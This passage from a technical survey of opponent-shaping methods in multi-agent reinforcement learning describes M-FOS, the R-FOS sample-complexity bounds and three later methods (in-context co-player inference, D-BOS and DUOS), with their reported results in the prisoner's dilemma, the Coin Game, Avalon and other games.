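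Lu and colleagues trained M-FOS with both proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a standard reinforcement learning method, and a genetic algorithm, which repeatedly keeps and varies the best policies. They used the better result for each opponent, and the choice of algorithm made a large difference. Each cell shows M-FOS's average reward per round, followed by its opponent's, over a run of 100 updates.

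| Opponent | M-FOS trained with PPO | M-FOS trained with a genetic algorithm |
|---|---|---|
| Naive learner | −0.51; −2.14 | −0.75; −1.69 |
| LOLA | −1.03; −1.02 | −0.73; −2.09 |

M-FOS first played tit-for-tat against the naive learner until $j$ cooperated often. It then alternated between defecting and a policy close to extortion, which makes cooperating worthwhile for $j$ but gives most of the benefit to $i$. The naive learner scored −2.14, lower than the −2 it could have guaranteed by always defecting. Its updates were too small to keep up with M-FOS's changes.

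In the Coin Game, M-FOS could not see the other learner's parameters, only the games from the previous episode. It scored 44.26 against a PPO learner, which scored −24.62. Two PPO learners playing each other scored 4.25 each. According to *Scaling Opponent Shaping to High Dimensional Games* (2023), M-FOS averages over a batch of games at each update to get all the information it needs to shape $j$. An agent that sees only one game between updates would have less evidence about $j$'s policy.

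Two M-FOS agents can train against each other without endless nested reasoning, because neither contains an explicit model of the other. But each is then an independent learner in the larger game, so the moving-target problem returns. Lu and colleagues made this training more stable by starting with naive opponents and gradually replacing them with other M-FOS agents. The trained agents cooperated in the prisoner's dilemma, with an average reward of −1.01.

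*Multi-agent cooperation through learning-aware policy gradients* (2024) presents a later method that also works without access to $j$'s parameters. Its agents extort naive learners and cooperate with other learning-aware agents, without being told which kind they face.

### How much experience shaping may require

In *Analysing the Sample Complexity of Opponent Shaping*, Fung, Wan and colleagues (2024) studied how much experience a method like M-FOS needs to learn to shape a naive learner. They replaced M-FOS's neural network with a table and rounded all policy parameters to a grid. Their algorithm, R-FOS, tries each combination of a state and an action in the larger game until it has enough data to estimate the consequences.

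If the state consists of all $n$ agents' parameters, the number of steps on which R-FOS may still be far from optimal is at most proportional to

$$\frac{N_{\text{states}}^2\, N_{\text{actions}}}{\varepsilon^3(1-\gamma)^6}$$

apart from logarithmic factors, where $\varepsilon$ is the permitted learning error. $N_{\text{states}}$ and $N_{\text{actions}}$ are upper limits on how many states and actions the larger game has after rounding. Each policy is a table with $d = |S||A|$ entries, one for each state and action of the original game. With a grid spacing of $\lambda$, the limits are

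$$N_{\text{states}} = \Bigl(1 + \tfrac{2}{\lambda}\sqrt{nd}\Bigr)^{nd}, \qquad N_{\text{actions}} = \Bigl(1 + \tfrac{2}{\lambda}\sqrt{d}\Bigr)^{d}$$

Rounding causes a further error, which shrinks as the grid gets finer. With two agents in the prisoner's dilemma, five states, two actions and a spacing of 0.1, the numerator is about $10^{96}$.

The second version uses the record of past play, instead of the parameters, as the state. For a record of length $h$, $N_{\text{states}}$ becomes $d^{nh}$. In matching pennies, which has one state, two actions and two players, $N_{\text{states}}^2$ is $16^h$, so each additional round in the record multiplies the bound by 16.

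Fung and colleagues couldn't test the first version even in matching pennies, because the table didn't fit in memory. They tested the second version with records of two, three and four rounds, after reducing $i$'s choices to heads or tails. The growth in the number of episodes was consistent with the predicted factor of 16, although they ran each test only three times.

These formulas are upper bounds for R-FOS, so they don't prove that every method needs an exponential amount of experience. A neural network can apply what it learns about one policy to similar ones, while R-FOS has to learn about each grid point separately. But the neural version of M-FOS has no comparable guarantee on how much experience it needs.

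### Shaping without access to the other agent's parameters

Researchers now try to shape $j$ without seeing its parameters or keeping a belief over them. *Multi-agent cooperation through in-context co-player inference* (Weis, Wołczyk and colleagues, 2026) trains a network to work out during a game how $j$ plays. *Differentiable Belief-based Opponent Shaping* (Sane, Sivachandran and Paleja, 2026) presents a method for influencing what $j$ believes about $i$. The most recent method, from *Discovering Update Rules for Opponent Shaping in General-Sum Games* (Lee, Wang and colleagues, 2026), trains a network to produce $i$'s policy updates.

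| Method | How it handles $j$'s current policy | How it handles changes in $j$ |
|---|---|---|
| Weis and colleagues | Learns to infer it from the history of the game | Learns to predict adaptation within a game; treats changes between games as part of the environment |
| Sane and colleagues | Assumes a fixed response to each belief about $i$ | Assumes that $j$ updates its belief by Bayes' rule |
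| Lee and colleagues | Estimates it by counting $j$'s actions | Learns to shape them by training against simulated learners |

#### Inferring the other agent's policy during a game

Weis and colleagues trained agents on 100-round games of the prisoner's dilemma. Each agent's network chooses actions based on the whole history of the current game. Half of the training games are against another learning agent, and the rest are against policies that depend only on the previous round, each with five randomly chosen probabilities. The agent isn't told which kind of opponent it has. The grid of 161,051 candidates approximates these one-round policies, but the network learns from a sample of them instead of assigning a probability to each.

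Agents trained on this mixture learned to cooperate with each other. They learned to defect instead if the experimenters identified their opponents at the start of each game, or if they trained only against other learning agents. These results held for both a standard learning algorithm and a new one based on the embedded Bayesian agents described earlier. The new algorithm trains a network to predict how the game will continue and favours actions with better predicted outcomes. Each experiment used ten training runs.

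Further experiments suggest why the mixture leads to cooperation. An agent trained only against the random policies learned to recognise its opponent's policy and respond well within a single game. Weis and colleagues then froze this agent and trained a second one against it. The second agent learned to extort the first, because it could influence how the first one adapted. When two agents that had learned to extort trained against each other, each pushed the other towards cooperation, and both eventually cooperated.

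Agent $j$'s parameters stay fixed during a game, so $j$ can adapt only through the history it reads. In the prisoner's dilemma, $i$ sees the same history and has to infer only how $j$ responds to it. The problem would be harder if $j$ also had private observations. Between games, each agent updates its parameters without modelling the other's updates. The method therefore relies on training against a mixture of opponents to produce cooperation, and the experiments tested this only in the prisoner's dilemma.

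#### Shaping a belief instead of a policy

Sane and colleagues studied games in which players have hidden roles, such as spy or loyal team member. Their method, D-BOS, represents $j$ by its belief about $i$'s role. With $|Z|$ possible roles, this belief has only $|Z|-1$ dimensions, no matter how many parameters $j$'s policy has.

Suppose $j$ thinks $i$ is equally likely to be a spy or loyal, and $i$'s policy approves a mission with probability 0.3 if $i$ is a spy and 0.6 if $i$ is loyal. When $i$ approves a mission, $j$'s belief that $i$ is a spy falls to 1/3 by Bayes' rule. If $i$ changed its policy to approve with probability 0.6 in both roles, the same action would leave $j$'s belief at 0.5. D-BOS calculates how small changes in $i$'s policy would affect $j$'s belief over the next $k$ steps, and uses a learned estimate of how valuable those beliefs are to $i$. Depending on the game, this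 can lead $i$ to hide its role or reveal it.

The calculation assumes that $j$ knows how $i$ behaves in each role and interprets $i$'s actions accordingly. It also requires an estimate of what $j$ thinks $i$ can see. If errors in this estimate change the log-probability of $i$'s actions by at most $\epsilon$ per step, the total error in the predicted belief after $k$ steps is at most $2k\epsilon$. For $\epsilon = 0.05$ and $k = 5$, the bound is 0.5, out of a maximum error of 2. Looking further ahead can therefore make the calculation less reliable.

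Sane and colleagues compared D-BOS with ordinary PPO, which doesn't try to shape beliefs. The figures after "±" are standard errors.

| Game and measure | PPO | Best D-BOS result |
|---|---|---|
| Avalon, win rate | 0.343 ± 0.032 | 0.557 ± 0.048 ($k=1$) |
| Rescue-the-General, win rate | 0.101 ± 0.042 | 0.205 ± 0.138 ($k=3$) |
| A multi-player Coin Game, return | −4.960 ± 0.147 | −4.227 ± 0.848 ($k=5$) |

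The improvement is clear only in Avalon, a game about finding spies on a five-player team. The best version in Avalon kept a separate belief estimate for each of the other players. In the other two games, the standard error of the D-BOS result is larger than its advantage over PPO. In Rescue-the-General, lengthening the lookahead to five steps reduced the win rate to 0.066.

Sane and colleagues didn't include LOLA or M-FOS in their experiments because they considered that running them in these games would take too much computation. The other players' networks were learning throughout training, but D-BOS doesn't model how their parameters change. It models only what those players infer about $i$ during a game, which is a much smaller problem than predicting how they learn. It is unknown whether D-BOS would work against players that hadn't trained alongside it.

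#### Discovering an update rule

Lee and colleagues' method, DUOS, separates $i$'s policy from the rule that updates it. A neural network learns this rule in advance and stays fixed during play. In the prisoner's dilemma, the agents play 20-round matches. After each match, the network receives $i$'s payoffs and a summary of play, including how often $j$ cooperated in the first round and after each possible outcome. It then adjusts $i$'s five probabilities of cooperating.

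The summary contains a direct but rough estimate of $j$'s five parameters, because a single match shows $j$'s first move only once and its response to each of the four outcomes fewer than five times on average. The network has a memory, so it can combine evidence across matches.

DUOS learns its rule from many simulated learning runs of 100 matches each. At first, 40% of the runs are against a copy of itself, 40% against naive learners, and the rest against players that almost always cooperate or almost always defect. Later training adds opponents that have learned to exploit the current rule. The training program uses both players' policies to calculate expected rewards exactly, but DUOS doesn't need $j$'s policy once training ends.

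In the prisoner's dilemma, DUOS and a naive learner both began by cooperating in about half of the rounds. After 50 matches, the naive learner was cooperating in 92.9% of rounds and DUOS in 16.4%. Lee and colleagues then repeated the runs with DUOS using its final policy from the first match. The naive learner cooperated in 14.1% of rounds, so the 92.9% rate had depended on how DUOS changed its policy over time. Against a copy of itself, DUOS cooperated in 99.8% of the final rounds.

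Lee and colleagues also held tournaments in five games, scaling the scores in each from 0 for the worst method to 1 for the best. Among the methods that played all five, DUOS had the highest average score, 0.815. The method from *Scaling Opponent Shaping to High Dimensional Games* scored 0.713, M-FOS scored 0.614 and the naive learner scored 0.391. Unlike DUOS, M-FOS could see its opponents' policies in the four games with payoff tables. In the prisoner's dilemma, DUOS earned less than its opponent in six of its eight pairings but had the highest average reward, because it often reached outcomes good for both players.

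The rule transfers only partly to other games. DUOS applied its prisoner's dilemma rule to two games it hadn't trained on. It came third in Chicken and fifth in Stag Hunt, where two players do best by hunting together. Rules trained separately for each game scored higher.

The Coin Game has too many states for DUOS to adjust each one separately, so Lee and colleagues trained a version that only rescales ordinary reinforcement learning updates. This version learned to leave the updates almost unchanged, so it was effectively an independent learner, and it came third out of five. Lee and colleagues attribute this to the limited form of the rule, which can shrink or reverse an ordinary update but can't produce a different kind.
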